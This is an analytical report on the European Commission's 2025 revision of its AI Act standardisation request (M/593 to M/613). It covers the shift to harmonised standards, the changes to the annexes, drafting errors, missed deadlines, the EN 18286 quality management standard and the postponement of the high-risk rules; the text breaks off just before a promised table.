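# The 2025 revision of the EU's AI standardisation request (M/593) to match the adopted AI Act

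## What the 2023 request was and why it had to be revised

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Articles 9 to 15 set broad essential requirements for these systems. Providers must, for example, manage risks, govern their data and keep logs, but the articles give few figures or test methods. Technical standards supply that detail. CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering), both private bodies, write these standards after the European Commission asks them to in a formal decision called a standardisation request.

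The Commission made its first AI standardisation request (C(2023) 3215, also numbered M/593) on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. On 23 June 2025 it repealed that request and adopted a new one, C(2025) 3871 (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*, 2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) refers to the new request as "its Amendment M/613". Although the 2025 request legally replaced the first, "amendment" still describes the work, since the same two bodies continued with the same ten subjects.

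### How a standard gains legal effect

European standards are voluntary, but a few acquire a kind of legal force through a procedure that begins under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) and ends under the AI Act.

Each year the Commission publishes a work programme of the standards it intends to request, though in urgent cases it can skip this step. After consulting the standards bodies and others, it adopts each request as a decision that sets a deadline and the content the standards must have. The standards bodies then have one month to accept or refuse. Only representatives of the national standards bodies may vote on that answer, under a rule the EU added in 2022.

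If the request is accepted, drafting starts. AI standards are drafted in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the committee's experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but do not draft.

After CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, the Commission and the standards bodies assess whether it complies with the request, under Article 10(5) of Regulation 1025/2012. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, Article 10(6) then requires the Commission to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that publication takes a separate decision. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management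 system for EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the two bodies adopted EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers, on 12 July 2026. That adoption alone gave the standard no effect under the AI Act.

Once a harmonised standard is cited in the Official Journal, the AI Act's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* requires authorities to presume that a high-risk system which follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. This presumption of conformity applies only to those requirements, and a provider remains free to prove compliance some other way. The presumption is valuable because an authority that doubts the system has the burden of proving that it falls short.

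Everything in this procedure turns on the word "harmonised". Regulation 1025/2012 distinguishes three kinds of document:

- A European standard is any standard that a European standards body has adopted.
- A harmonised standard is a European standard that rests on a Commission request "for the application of Union harmonisation legislation", meaning EU law that sets common rules for the whole single market.
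- A European standardisation deliverable is any other technical specification from such a body, short of a full standard.

Two standards could have identical wording, yet one could be harmonised and the other not, depending on the request behind each. The AI Act uses this definition of a harmonised standard, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 121* shows, and only harmonised standards can bring the presumption of conformity.

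### What the Commission asked for in 2023

The Commission started early because standards take a long time to develop. It circulated a first draft of the request on 20 May 2022, when the AI Act was still a year-old proposal. According to CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*, a note on the views of the European trade union confederation, the aim was to have standards ready when the Act began to apply, then expected around the turn of 2025. The German digital industry association Bitkom, in its *Standardisation Request AI*, welcomed a request that ran in parallel with the legislative process. In its second draft, *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), the Commission wrote of preparing the technical ground for the future Act.

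The Commission adopted the request on 22 May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it. They had to submit a work programme by 22 September 2023, report every six months and finish by 30 April 2025. The law firm CMS summarised the ten subject areas in *Igniting the Path to Trustworthy AI*, soon after the request was adopted. The right-hand column below adds the corresponding article of the final Act for each area.

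| Subject area | What the standards were to specify | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuous process, over the system's whole life, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | 9 |
| Datasets | Data governance, from collection and preparation to bias and the quality of training, validation and test data | 10 |
| Record keeping | Automatic logging of events, for traceability and later monitoring | 12 |
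| Transparency | Designs that let users understand the output, and instructions on capabilities, limits and maintenance | 13 |
| Human oversight | Measures for the provider to build in before sale, and measures for the user to apply | 14 |
| Accuracy | Metrics and levels, with tools to measure one against the other | 15 |
| Robustness | Ways to deal with errors, faults and inconsistencies, also in systems that go on learning after deployment | 15 |
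| Cybersecurity | Protection against malicious attempts to alter a system's behaviour or performance | 15 |
| Quality management | An organisation-wide system for providers, with particular regard to smaller firms | 17 |
| Conformity assessment | Procedures for checking systems and providers, and criteria for the competence of those who check | 43 |

An annex spelled out the content in more detail. Critics of the Act had complained that its use of "accuracy" confused a single statistical measure with performance in general. A cancer test can score high on accuracy and still miss many of the cancers. In *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request*, written for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Shrishak (2023) welcomed the Commission's definition of accuracy in the annex as the system's capability to perform its task, and its warning against confusing this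 with the statistical sense. The Commission thus used the request to settle the meaning of a legal term while Parliament and Council were still negotiating the law.

In 2023 the Commission asked for "European standards or European standardisation deliverables", not harmonised standards. The title of the decision, reproduced in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *M/593*, describes the requested documents as "in support of Union policy on artificial intelligence". The wording had to be cautious because there was no harmonisation legislation to apply. The European Parliament did not vote on its negotiating position on the AI Act until 14 June 2023, three weeks after the Commission had adopted the request.

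Commentators at the time tended to miss this. Shrishak wrote that authorities would treat companies that met the standards as complying with the Act, and CMS described the presumption of conformity as the default for any standard that the Commission requests. Both descriptions matched the Commission's eventual aim but not the standards it had just requested.

### Three reasons, and how much each of them required

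The Commission gives three reasons for the revision in recital 6 of the 2025 request, though they are not equally strong. Now that the Act had been adopted, the request should concern harmonised standards; its content should reflect the final text of the Act; and the standards bodies had reported significant delays, so they needed a new deadline. The Commission gives the same reasons at greater length in the draft it notified on 14 January 2025, *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025).

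The need for harmonised standards made the revision unavoidable. Whether a standard meets the definition of "harmonised" depends on the request behind it, and the 2023 request supported a policy rather than a law. JTC 21 had not finished its standards when the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but a standard written in answer to that request would have been only a European standard, even if it was completed later and matched the Act well. If the Commission had cited such a standard in the Official Journal anyway, any opponent of the standard would have had an easy argument against the citation.

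The Act also removed the Commission's discretion over whether to request standards. Under Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission "may" request them, but Article 40(2) of the AI Act requires it to issue requests covering all the requirements for high-risk systems "without undue delay". The Commission must also tell the standards bodies that their work has to be clear and consistent with existing product standards, and demand evidence of their best efforts. It adopted the 2023 request before these duties existed, so it could hardly have relied on that request to meet them.

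A comparison with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, suggests that the Commission needed a second decision on AI because it had adopted the first before the AI Act existed, to gain time. The Commission also drafted its Cyber Resilience Act request while that law was only a proposal, and the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to European Standards Organisations* uses the same formula, "in support of Union policy". But the Commission waited until the law existed before adopting that request. It adopted the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) a little over three months after the date of the Cyber Resilience Act, so the request was in support of a numbered regulation from the start.

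The mismatch between the request and the final Act is a weaker but real reason for the revision. The Commission had based the 2023 annex on its own proposal of April 2021, which the legislators then changed. A standard is checked against the request under Article 10(5) and against the law under Article 10(6). If the Commission had left the annex alone, a JTC 21 standard could have passed one check and failed the other wherever the request and the Act differed.

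In the January 2025 draft, the European Commission mentioned only "further clarification" in the Act compared with the proposal, and recital 6 of the 2025 request said that the scope and technical content of the standards should stay the same. If so, the drafters could have worked from the final Act without waiting for a new annex, and presumably did. Aligning the request with the Act made it coherent and removed a legal risk, but the need for alignment probably would not have forced a new decision by itself, at least not promptly.

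CEN and CENELEC disclosed the delays in their joint half-yearly report of September 2024, seven months before the deadline. CMS had already pointed out in 2023 that most standards take three to four years, while the Commission had allowed just under two. In its January 2025 draft, the European Commission attributed the delays to the subject itself, because product-safety methods were new to AI standardisation and nobody had previously written detailed, verifiable specifications for risks to fundamental rights within a product-safety framework. In slides for national officials (Council of the European Union, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025), the JTC 21 secretariat added that consensus takes time and that many of the experts who had joined were new to writing standards.

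Strictly speaking, the delays required a new decision, because the deadline was part of the Commission's decision and only the Commission could move it. The deadline also affected funding. Under Article 17 of Regulation 1025/2012, EU grants for drafting standards are normally payable only if the standards body adopts the standard within the period set in the request, and CEN and CENELEC hold several such grants for the AI Act. More seriously, the 2023 request was to expire on 28 February 2026. Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, reported in April 2025 that the standards bodies expected the work to run into 2026, so the request might lapse before they finished.

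The delays required only new dates, which the Commission covered in a few short clauses of the January 2025 draft. Delay cannot explain a new annex or the move to harmonised standards.

The September report cannot explain the decision to revise either, because the decision came first. The Commission listed a "Revision of standardisation request in support of Union policy on artificial intelligence" as Action 15 in *The 2024 annual Union work programme for European standardisation* (2024). It adopted the programme on 2 February 2024, as the Commission's copy shows, and published it on 15 February. (The 2025 request cites the publication date and gives the document number with the wrong prefix.) The adoption came about seven months before the September report, and before the standards bodies' first report was due on 22 March 2024.

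The entry for Action 15 does not mention deadlines or delay. Its legal reference is still the 2021 proposal, and its stated purpose is to support "the upcoming act on artificial intelligence". It lists the ten areas of the 2023 request and three more: biometric identification, the resource performance of AI systems, and energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. The last two came from the December 2023 political agreement on the Act. None of the three has its own entry in the list of standards the Commission requested in 2025, so the revision was narrower than planned.

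Other documents support this. The European Commission had already written in the December 2022 draft that it might amend the request after the Act's adoption to ask for harmonised standards. In early 2024, André, an official in its digital department, presented a "first" and an "amended" request as successive stages of one plan in his slides, *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*. The amended request was apparently due in the second or third quarter of 2024. The timetable may already have been uncertain, because his slides give the deadline for the standards as "exact date TBC", although the adopted request had fixed it at 30 April 2025.

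A revision was therefore coming in any case, and the delays added new dates to it but did not determine its form. In January 2025 the Commission still planned to amend the 2023 request by changing phrases and dates and replacing the annex. By June it had decided, as a matter of convenience, to repeal the whole decision, citing the number of changes and "the interest of clarity". Under the January draft, the 2023 request would have continued to apply if CEN or CENELEC rejected the changes. JTC 21 could then have kept working under a valid request until February 2026, but with no assurance that the resulting standards would give a presumption of conformity.

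## What changed in the wording and content of the request

In its January 2025 draft, the European Commission proposed changing the 2023 request largely by search and replace. One clause replaced "European standards" with "harmonised standards" in seven recitals, three articles and the title of Annex I, which lists the requested documents. Others replaced the references to the AI Act proposal and to "Union policy", moved the dates, and substituted a new Annex II, which sets out what the standards must contain.

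These instructions would have left the request inconsistent, as a comparison with the European Commission's *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), the authentic German version of the 2023 request, shows. Recital 17, which the draft did not change, would still have described the AI Act as under negotiation, while Article 1 cited it as law. The worst gap was in Annex I, where the replacement clause covered only the title, so the ten entries below it would still have referred to European standards rather than harmonised standards. The Commission did say in a recital that it wanted to change every reference, and a lawyer could probably have inferred the intended meaning from that. But harmonised status was the main reason for the revision, so leaving it to interpretation would have been unwise. The Commission could have corrected the amending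 text instead of repealing the old decision, but a new text was safer.

In the 2025 request, the European Commission asked for standards "in continuation of the work started" under the 2023 request and told CEN and CENELEC to update their existing work programme, not to write another. The Commission calls the 2025 request "an amended version" in its reply to the European Ombudsman, and iTeh's catalogue entry *M/613* has the label "Artificial Intelligence_Amd 1 to M/593". Legally, however, no amended 2023 request exists, so new standards have to be based on C(2025) 3871.

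The loose label has probably caused at least one mistake. Under the new Annex II, each harmonised standard must refer to the 2025 decision. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft quality management standard that went out for comment in October, gives its legal basis as "M/613 C(2023) 3215", which pairs the new request number with the repealed 2023 decision.

### New references, same ten areas

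| | 2023 request | January 2025 draft | 2025 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | New decision | Amends the 2023 request | Repeals and replaces the 2023 request |
| Documents requested | European standards or European standardisation deliverables | Harmonised standards or standardisation deliverables | Harmonised standards and European standardisation deliverables |
| Legal reference | Proposal for the AI Act | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 |
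| Purpose in the title | Union policy on AI | Regulation 2024/1689 | High-risk AI systems, in support of Regulation 2024/1689 |

The title's mention of high-risk systems is new, but the Commission had already aimed the 2023 request at systems that the proposed Act classed as high-risk. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the request leaves out the Act's obligations for general-purpose models, such as large language models, but that the standards should work for high-risk systems that have such a model as a component.

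The ten areas in Annex I are the same in all three texts, but the Commission made the obligation stricter by changing the words that link standards and deliverables. In the European Commission's *Anhänge des Durchführungsbeschlusses der Kommission über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), the annexes to the first request, every entry specifies European standards "and/or" standardisation deliverables. CEN and CENELEC could therefore have answered any of them with only a deliverable, a lesser document than a standard. Nine of the ten entries in the 2025 request specify harmonised standards "and if necessary" deliverables, so each of those nine areas needs at least one harmonised standard.

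The exception is conformity assessment, where the Commission wrote "or". A harmonised standard would add less there, because the presumption of conformity concerns the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, while Article 43 sets out how to check a system against them.

### The rules in Annex II

In 2023 the European Commission described in its own words what each standard should contain. On datasets, for example, it asked for procedures to detect "proxy discrimination", in which a system disadvantages a group through data that stand in for a protected trait, such as a postcode for ethnic origin. In 2025 it replaced most of these descriptions with one repeated requirement, that the specifications "comprehensively cover all elements" of the matching article of the Act.

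The revised annex points to the Act's articles instead of paraphrasing them. This removes the risk that the request and the law diverge, which had been one reason for the revision. The annex may also need less rewriting when the Act is amended, as it was in 2026 according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). But the revision dropped some guidance. The annex no longer mentions proxy discrimination or requires that market surveillance authorities, as well as companies, be able to use the risk management specifications.

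CEN and CENELEC must treat the standards for the ten areas as "one system" that covers Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 completely. The January draft mentioned only the essential requirements in this passage, and the Commission added Articles 17 and 43 later. Annex I has no separate entry for Article 11, on technical documentation, so the other standards, particularly the one on quality management, have to cover it.

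A single standard may be incomplete, as long as it lists every applicable requirement that it covers only partly or not at all. These gaps are listed in Annex Z, a table at the back of each harmonised standard that matches its clauses to the Act. Drafters must also structure the standard so that readers can tell the clauses needed for legal compliance from the rest.

The Act's definitions prevail over those in a standard, which may not contradict them or define other terms in a way that defeats the purpose of the Act. If a definition differs without contradicting the Act, the foreword and Annex Z must disclose the difference. The quality management draft, for example, adopts the Act's definition of "substantial modification" but replaces a reference to the essential requirements with the broader "applicable regulatory requirements". CEN-CENELEC flagged this in a note beside the definition,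 but not in the foreword or the annex, where the request requires it.

The strictest rules concern references from one standard to another. A normative reference makes the text of a second document binding on anyone who follows the first. If the second document refers to a third, users and the Commission officials who check the standard must follow the chain to find out what it requires. The Commission therefore wants drafters to avoid chains, and to make them "clear and specific" where they remain. Drafters cannot claim that a clause covers a legal requirement if the clause only refers to another standard that addresses it.

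This affects at least one planned JTC 21 standard. The dataset standard relies on a separate bias standard for two points of Article 10, so it would have to state that dependence and leave coverage of those points to the bias standard.

These rules were already in the January draft when Commission officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025. The Commission said the main problems they found were the level of detail of the technical requirements, the interplay between standards, and the standards' structure and scope. Annex II covers nearly the same subjects, so the rules were at least aimed at real faults.

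Finally, the Commission tightened the conditions for using texts from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. In 2023 it allowed CEN and CENELEC to adopt such texts if the result was consistent with European "values and specificities". The 2025 request replaces this vague criterion with compatibility with the Act's definitions, objectives, requirements and obligations. The Commission also strengthened the wording between the January draft and the final version in June. The draft listed compatibility among the "conditions" for using an international standard, while under the final recital harmonised standards "should not be based on" one unless CEN and CENELEC can ensure compatibility. A recital does not bind like an article, but the Commission decides which standards to cite, so drafters have good reason to follow it.

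### Quality management: why ISO/IEC 42001 would not do

Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system. This must include a strategy for regulatory compliance, procedures for design and testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, published in December 2023, was an obvious candidate for the standard. Many firms had an interest in using it because one certificate might have worked both inside and outside the EU.

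The Commission rejected the international standard. According to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act as adopted. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission justified the rejection by citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and a different overall objective.

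Both depend on whom the system is supposed to protect. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and it covers harms to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The JRC points out that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI. For a bank with a credit-scoring system, the risks to those objectives include bad loans and lost customers. Wrongly refusing a small group of good borrowers may barely add to these risks, so the bank could manage them very well and still do little to prevent exactly the sort of harm the Act addresses.

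The Commission's objection seems sound, but its public account slightly oversimplifies what followed. In its FAQ, the Commission gives the mismatch as its reason for requesting a new quality management standard, but it had already requested one in May 2023, seven months before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. The assessment ruled out the quickest way to meet that request, which was to adopt the international text unchanged.

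JTC 21 wrote its own standard but reused parts of ISO/IEC 42001. In the October 2025 draft, the rule on documenting nonconformities is identical to the one in ISO/IEC 42001, the rule on handling them is adapted from it, and an annex maps the two documents clause by clause. The draft has a different aim, because it defines "quality" as compliance with regulatory requirements. CEN-CENELEC notes that this departs from ISO 9001, the general quality standard, where quality includes meeting customer expectations.

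The draft's version of Annex Z, Annex ZA, also shows how the rule on gaps applies. Most points of Article 17(1) have a matching clause. The entry for risk management adds the condition that the provider must also have a risk management system that complies with Article 9. Article 17(2), under which providers may fit the quality management system to the size of their organisation, is marked "Not covered". The draft covers only the first sentence of the first paragraph of Article 11.

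The second gap is awkward because the Commission had asked for all elements of Article 17 and for particular attention to small firms. The draft lets smaller providers scale down their system, but following it would give them no presumption that they had done so correctly. Annex II led to the gaps being disclosed but did not ensure full coverage. The Official Journal still published the reference to the finished standard, EN 18286:2026, which the Commission announced on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

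### Accuracy: where the Commission kept its own wording

Section 2.6 of Annex II, on accuracy, is one of the few places where the Commission still spells out the content instead of referring to the Act, probably because the Act contains little it could refer to. Article 15(3) only requires providers to declare a system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

The 2025 request defines accuracy almost exactly as the 2023 request did, as the capability to perform the task for which the system was designed, but the standards must now cover more duties for providers. In 2023 the standards had to enable providers to state their metrics and levels. Under the 2025 text they must require providers to select the metrics, measure them reliably and validate that they are effective, taking into account the risks the system poses. This should rule out picking a flattering metric and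 reporting it honestly, which could have satisfied the 2023 text.

The Commission did not ask for fixed thresholds, and the JRC doubts that a standard could set them for every high-risk system. The JRC expects general rules for justifying the choice of metric, plus more specific standards for fields such as computer vision and language processing.

The Act does not define accuracy, but it defines "performance" as the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose. The request's definition of accuracy is very hard to distinguish from this. The Commission avoided the confusion with statistical accuracy that critics had worried about, but it blurred two terms that the Act uses separately.

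### What the Commission dropped between January and June

The most substantial loss is in conformity assessment. In both the 2023 annex and the January draft, the Commission asked for criteria to judge the competence of the people who carry out the assessment. It dropped this request from the final text without giving a reason in the recitals.

The Commission may have deleted the competence criteria because of the checklist it uses to review harmonised standards. It told the Ombudsman that, under this checklist, requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's "competence or resources". The Act also sets competence rules for notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some systems. But providers assess many high-risk systems themselves, a case the request still covers, and the deleted criteria would have been useful for their staff.

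The Commission also softened a recital on public access. In March 2024 the Court of Justice had ruled, in *Public.Resource.Org*, that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards, which the standards bodies normally sell. In the draft, the Commission had CEN and CENELEC "recognise" that they might receive requests for access and that, if so, "access to the standard(s) has to be granted". In the final recital, it only notes that such requests are possible and cites the judgment. The ruling applies either way, but the standards bodies no longer have to endorse it by accepting the standardisation request.

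### Drafting slips

The Commission rewrote the request for clarity, but the 2025 text contains a surprising number of errors. The most serious is in Article 5, under which Implementing Decision "C(2019) 4281 in its version of 22 May 2023" would continue to apply if CEN and CENELEC refused the new request. The date is that of the 2023 AI request, but the number belongs to a decision on measuring volatile organic compounds in ambient air, according to the *Notification system*, the Commission's public list of draft requests.

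The January draft had the right number. The Commission had notified a change to the air-quality request only six weeks before that draft, so someone may have copied the clause from the wrong file. If the standards bodies had refused, it would have been unclear whether any AI request remained in force. They wrote standards under M/613, so the error had no practical effect.

The other slips are smaller:

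- Annex I still has "users" of AI systems, the proposal's term, where Annex II has "deployers", the Act's term for those who use a system professionally. Annex II sets the content, so "deployers" should decide the matter.
- Article 1 asks for "[new]" harmonised standards, with the brackets. They look like a leftover from a template. The title of Annex I has "new" without them, so the meaning is not in doubt.
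- Annex II refers to Directive 2001/95/EC on general product safety as existing legislation. Regulation (EU) 2023/988 had replaced that directive in December 2024. The citation was correct in 2023 and the Commission carried it over, even adding the full title and a link.
- Annex II promises specific requirements on human oversight in section 2.5 for particular kinds of system. The 2023 version had one, on remote biometric identification, but the new section 2.5 only points to Article 14.
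- A list of the essential requirements in Annex II stops at transparency and omits human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the January draft the sentence broke off at the same place, without a full stop. An editor seems to have finished the sentence but not the list.

None of these changes what the standards must cover, because the references to the Act's articles are correct where they matter.

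### The missing request on energy

The 2025 request does well against Article 40(2) of the Act on coverage, clarity and evidence of best efforts. But the article also requires the Commission to ask for deliverables on reporting and documentation that would improve the resource performance of AI systems, for instance by cutting the energy a high-risk system consumes over its life. The Commission must ask for deliverables on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models too.

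Annex I doesn't ask for the deliverables on the resource performance of high-risk AI systems or the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, although the Commission had planned both in its 2024 work programme. The request's title might explain the omission of general-purpose models, but not of high-risk systems, which are the subject of the request. In the recitals, the Commission mentions the other demands of Article 40(2) but not this one, and it doesn't explain the omission in its FAQ on the standards either.

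The legislators wrote "standardisation requests" in the plural, so the Commission could meet the duty with a separate decision. It had not publicly started on one by spring 2026. Its list of draft requests, which runs to April 2026, has two entries on AI, the drafts of December 2022 and January 2025, and neither is about energy.

JTC 21 included a clause on environmental sustainability in its draft quality management standard without being asked to. The draft's Annex ZA does not link that clause to any provision of the Act, so a provider who follows it gains no presumption of conformity.

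## The new deadlines and what happened to them

The new request required CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by 31 August 2025, and they missed the deadline for all of them. Their first standard for the AI Act appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. The consequences were relatively mild because the deadline for the standards, the expiry date of the request and the dates when providers must comply with the Act are all separate.

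| | Original date | New date | Who moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and final report due | 30 April 2025 | 31 August 2025 | Commission, in the 2025 request |
| Request expires | 28 February 2026 | 28 February 2027 | Commission, in the 2025 request |
| High-risk rules start for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Parliament and Council, in 2026 |
| High-risk rules start for AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Parliament and Council, in 2026 |

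The European Commission quoted both original dates for the request in its January 2025 draft, in the clauses that replaced them.

The Commission moved the deadline by only four months but the request's expiry date by a year. Under the 2023 request, CEN and CENELEC would have had ten months between the deadline and the expiry date, and now they have eighteen. The Commission explained that a new deadline called for a new expiry date, but it did not explain why the gap between the two dates should grow. It probably expected some standards to be late and wanted the request to still be valid when they arrived.

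### New controls on the work

The 2025 request set new dates and brought closer supervision. The European Commission gave CEN and CENELEC two months from notification to update their work programme, with detailed planning for each standard. They also had to give the Commission access to an overall project plan, and to report every three months instead of every six. If they thought they needed more time, they had to tell the Commission promptly.

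Besides progress, the reports must describe how CEN and CENELEC brought in small firms and civil society, kept the standards in line with EU law on fundamental rights and data protection, and took account of work by ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications. They must also include the evidence of "best efforts" that Article 40(2) obliges the Commission to request.

The Commission later misstated the reporting interval. In its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened on 26 September 2025, it wrote that CEN and CENELEC had to report "every 6 months". That was the interval in the 2023 request, which the Commission had repealed three months before the inquiry began. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the old figure. The error does not prove that the reports came only twice a year, but it was awkward because the Ombudsman had asked whether the Commission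 was monitoring the work in enough detail.

A bigger problem was that the planning and reporting requirements did not fit the deadline for the standards. The Commission adopted the request on 23 June 2025, 69 days before the standards were due, and CEN and CENELEC had up to a month to decide whether to accept it. If the Commission notified them on the day of adoption, the updated work programme was due on 23 August, eight days before the standards. If notification took eight days or longer, the programme was due after the standards deadline. Even with same-day notification, the first quarterly report was due on 23 September, more than three weeks after the final report.

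So the planning and reporting duties only made sense if the work went on after August.

### Why the Commission kept the August date

The Commission must have known that the date was unrealistic. CEN-CENELEC told Kroet in April 2025 that the work would run into 2026. The first drafts were still to come, and they would then need editing, consultations, votes and an assessment by the Commission. The Commission still adopted the August deadline two months later. It gave no reason for keeping that date, so any explanation is an inference.

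The Commission may simply have kept an earlier date without revising it. Its January draft set the deadline at 31 August 2025, which was then 229 days away. Consultation and adoption took 160 of those days, but the Commission did not move the deadline. It seems to have been working towards August even before that deadline became binding, since Kroet's April article gives August 2025 as the scheduled date, when the legal deadline was still 30 April. The date may be older still, because in slides from early 2024 the Commission apparently planned for the standards to arrive in the third or fourth quarter of 2025.

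Inertia doesn't explain much by itself, because the Commission could have changed a date when it revised the request between January and June. In those months it changed the request's legal form, dropped the competence criteria for assessors and rewrote several recitals.

The start date of the high-risk rules is a better explanation. In June 2025, the first of these rules were still due to apply on 2 August 2026. An August 2025 deadline left eleven months for the Commission to assess and cite the standards and for companies to implement them. A realistic deadline in 2026 would have left little of that time. By setting one, the Commission would also have admitted in a formal decision that the Act's timetable was at risk, before it had proposed to change that timetable.

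The Commission may also have wanted the standards bodies to be formally late. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can write "common specifications", its own technical rules that, like harmonised standards, give a presumption of conformity. One ground for doing so is that the standards bodies have missed the deadline in a request for harmonised standards. The 2023 request was not for harmonised standards, so missing its deadline probably would not have counted, but missing the August 2025 deadline did. The Commission also had to meet other conditions, and nothing shows that it chose the date for this purpose, but the early deadline strengthened its position.

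The Commission had already hinted at a fallback in April 2025, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet, in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, that it might consider "temporary alternative solutions to provide guidance to providers". This sounds softer than common specifications, but Regnier did not say what the solutions would be. He also said that the standards are not mandatory but would make compliance much easier.

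Missing the August deadline could cost CEN and CENELEC money, since EU grants for drafting standards normally depend on meeting the deadline in the request. If the Commission applied that rule strictly, it would withhold money from the people it was pressing to work faster. This is a reason to doubt that it ever meant to treat the deadline as final.

### The acceleration measures of October 2025

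Six weeks after the deadline, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise committees such as JTC 21, met on 14–16 October 2025 and adopted what CEN-CENELEC called an "exceptional package of measures". The new target was to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

The boards changed two stages of the process. First, they asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally do the drafting, would receive each text for information and final comments. Each draft would then go to public enquiry, where national standards bodies and other interested parties can comment.

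The boards also shortened the process after the enquiry. Normally the committee revises the draft in response to the comments, and the national members then hold a formal vote on the result. Under the October measures, CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote if the enquiry's outcome is positive. JTC 21 addresses the comments in the next version of the standard, which it starts preparing immediately after publication.

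This saves time but lowers quality. Even if a commenter found a gap in the dataset standard during the enquiry and JTC 21 agreed, the gap could still be in the published text. Companies would base their compliance on that text and might have to adapt when the next version came out. The Commission's assessment before citation would be the main remaining chance to catch the gap. The trade-off was probably defensible given how late the drafts were, and CEN-CENELEC described it as temporary.

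Even with these shortcuts, the standards bodies were openly planning from October 2025 to finish after 2 August 2026, when the first high-risk rules were to start. Unless legislators moved that date, providers would have to comply without the standards.

### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported in December 2025 that the Commission had proposed moving the start of the high-risk rules, so that providers would have to apply them only once support tools, including harmonised standards, were available.

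The proposal addressed a fair complaint that companies were about to face broad legal duties without the technical detail promised in the Act. But it also created a bad incentive, because many of the experts in JTC 21 come from companies that the Act will regulate, and slower drafting could have delayed those companies' obligations. There is no evidence that anyone in the committee planned to exploit this, but it would still have been odd to let a private committee's progress influence when a law takes effect.

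The legislators settled on calendar dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first high-risk rules would have started. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), it gives providers of systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses another 16 months, until 2 December 2027. The new date for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law is 2 August 2028, so the European Parliament expects the Act to take full effect in 2028.

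In the text it circulated during the negotiations, the Council of the EU (2026) cited "the delayed preparation of standards" as a reason for the change (recital 2), along with other delays in putting the Act into practice. The duties stayed largely the same. Mills reports that the obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight did not change for the listed uses, so JTC 21 could continue with its existing drafts.

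The postponement largely made up for the missed deadline. If CEN and CENELEC meet their target of late 2026, companies will have about as long to prepare as they would have had under the old timetable with standards ready by August 2025.

### What CEN and CENELEC have delivered

The quality management standard was the first to complete the process. *BS EN 18286 Artificial intelligence* (2025), a catalogue entry from the British standards body BSI, dates the draft for public comment to 30 October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the finished standard on 12 July 2026. The Commission then cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable under the Act on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard took 255 days to go from public comment to adoption and another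 94 to take legal effect, while the 2025 request had allowed 69 days for the whole process.

EN 18286 is mainly about how a provider organises itself, not about the essential requirements for the AI system. It gives providers a sound framework for managing compliance, but they still have to work out what counts as adequate data governance or human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement from July, therefore exaggerated in saying "This standard changes everything". The Commission had also not yet cited the standard.

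The standards on those subjects were unfinished in the summer of 2026. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists the committee's major projects as of July. The table below uses their titles to match them to the request's ten areas. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

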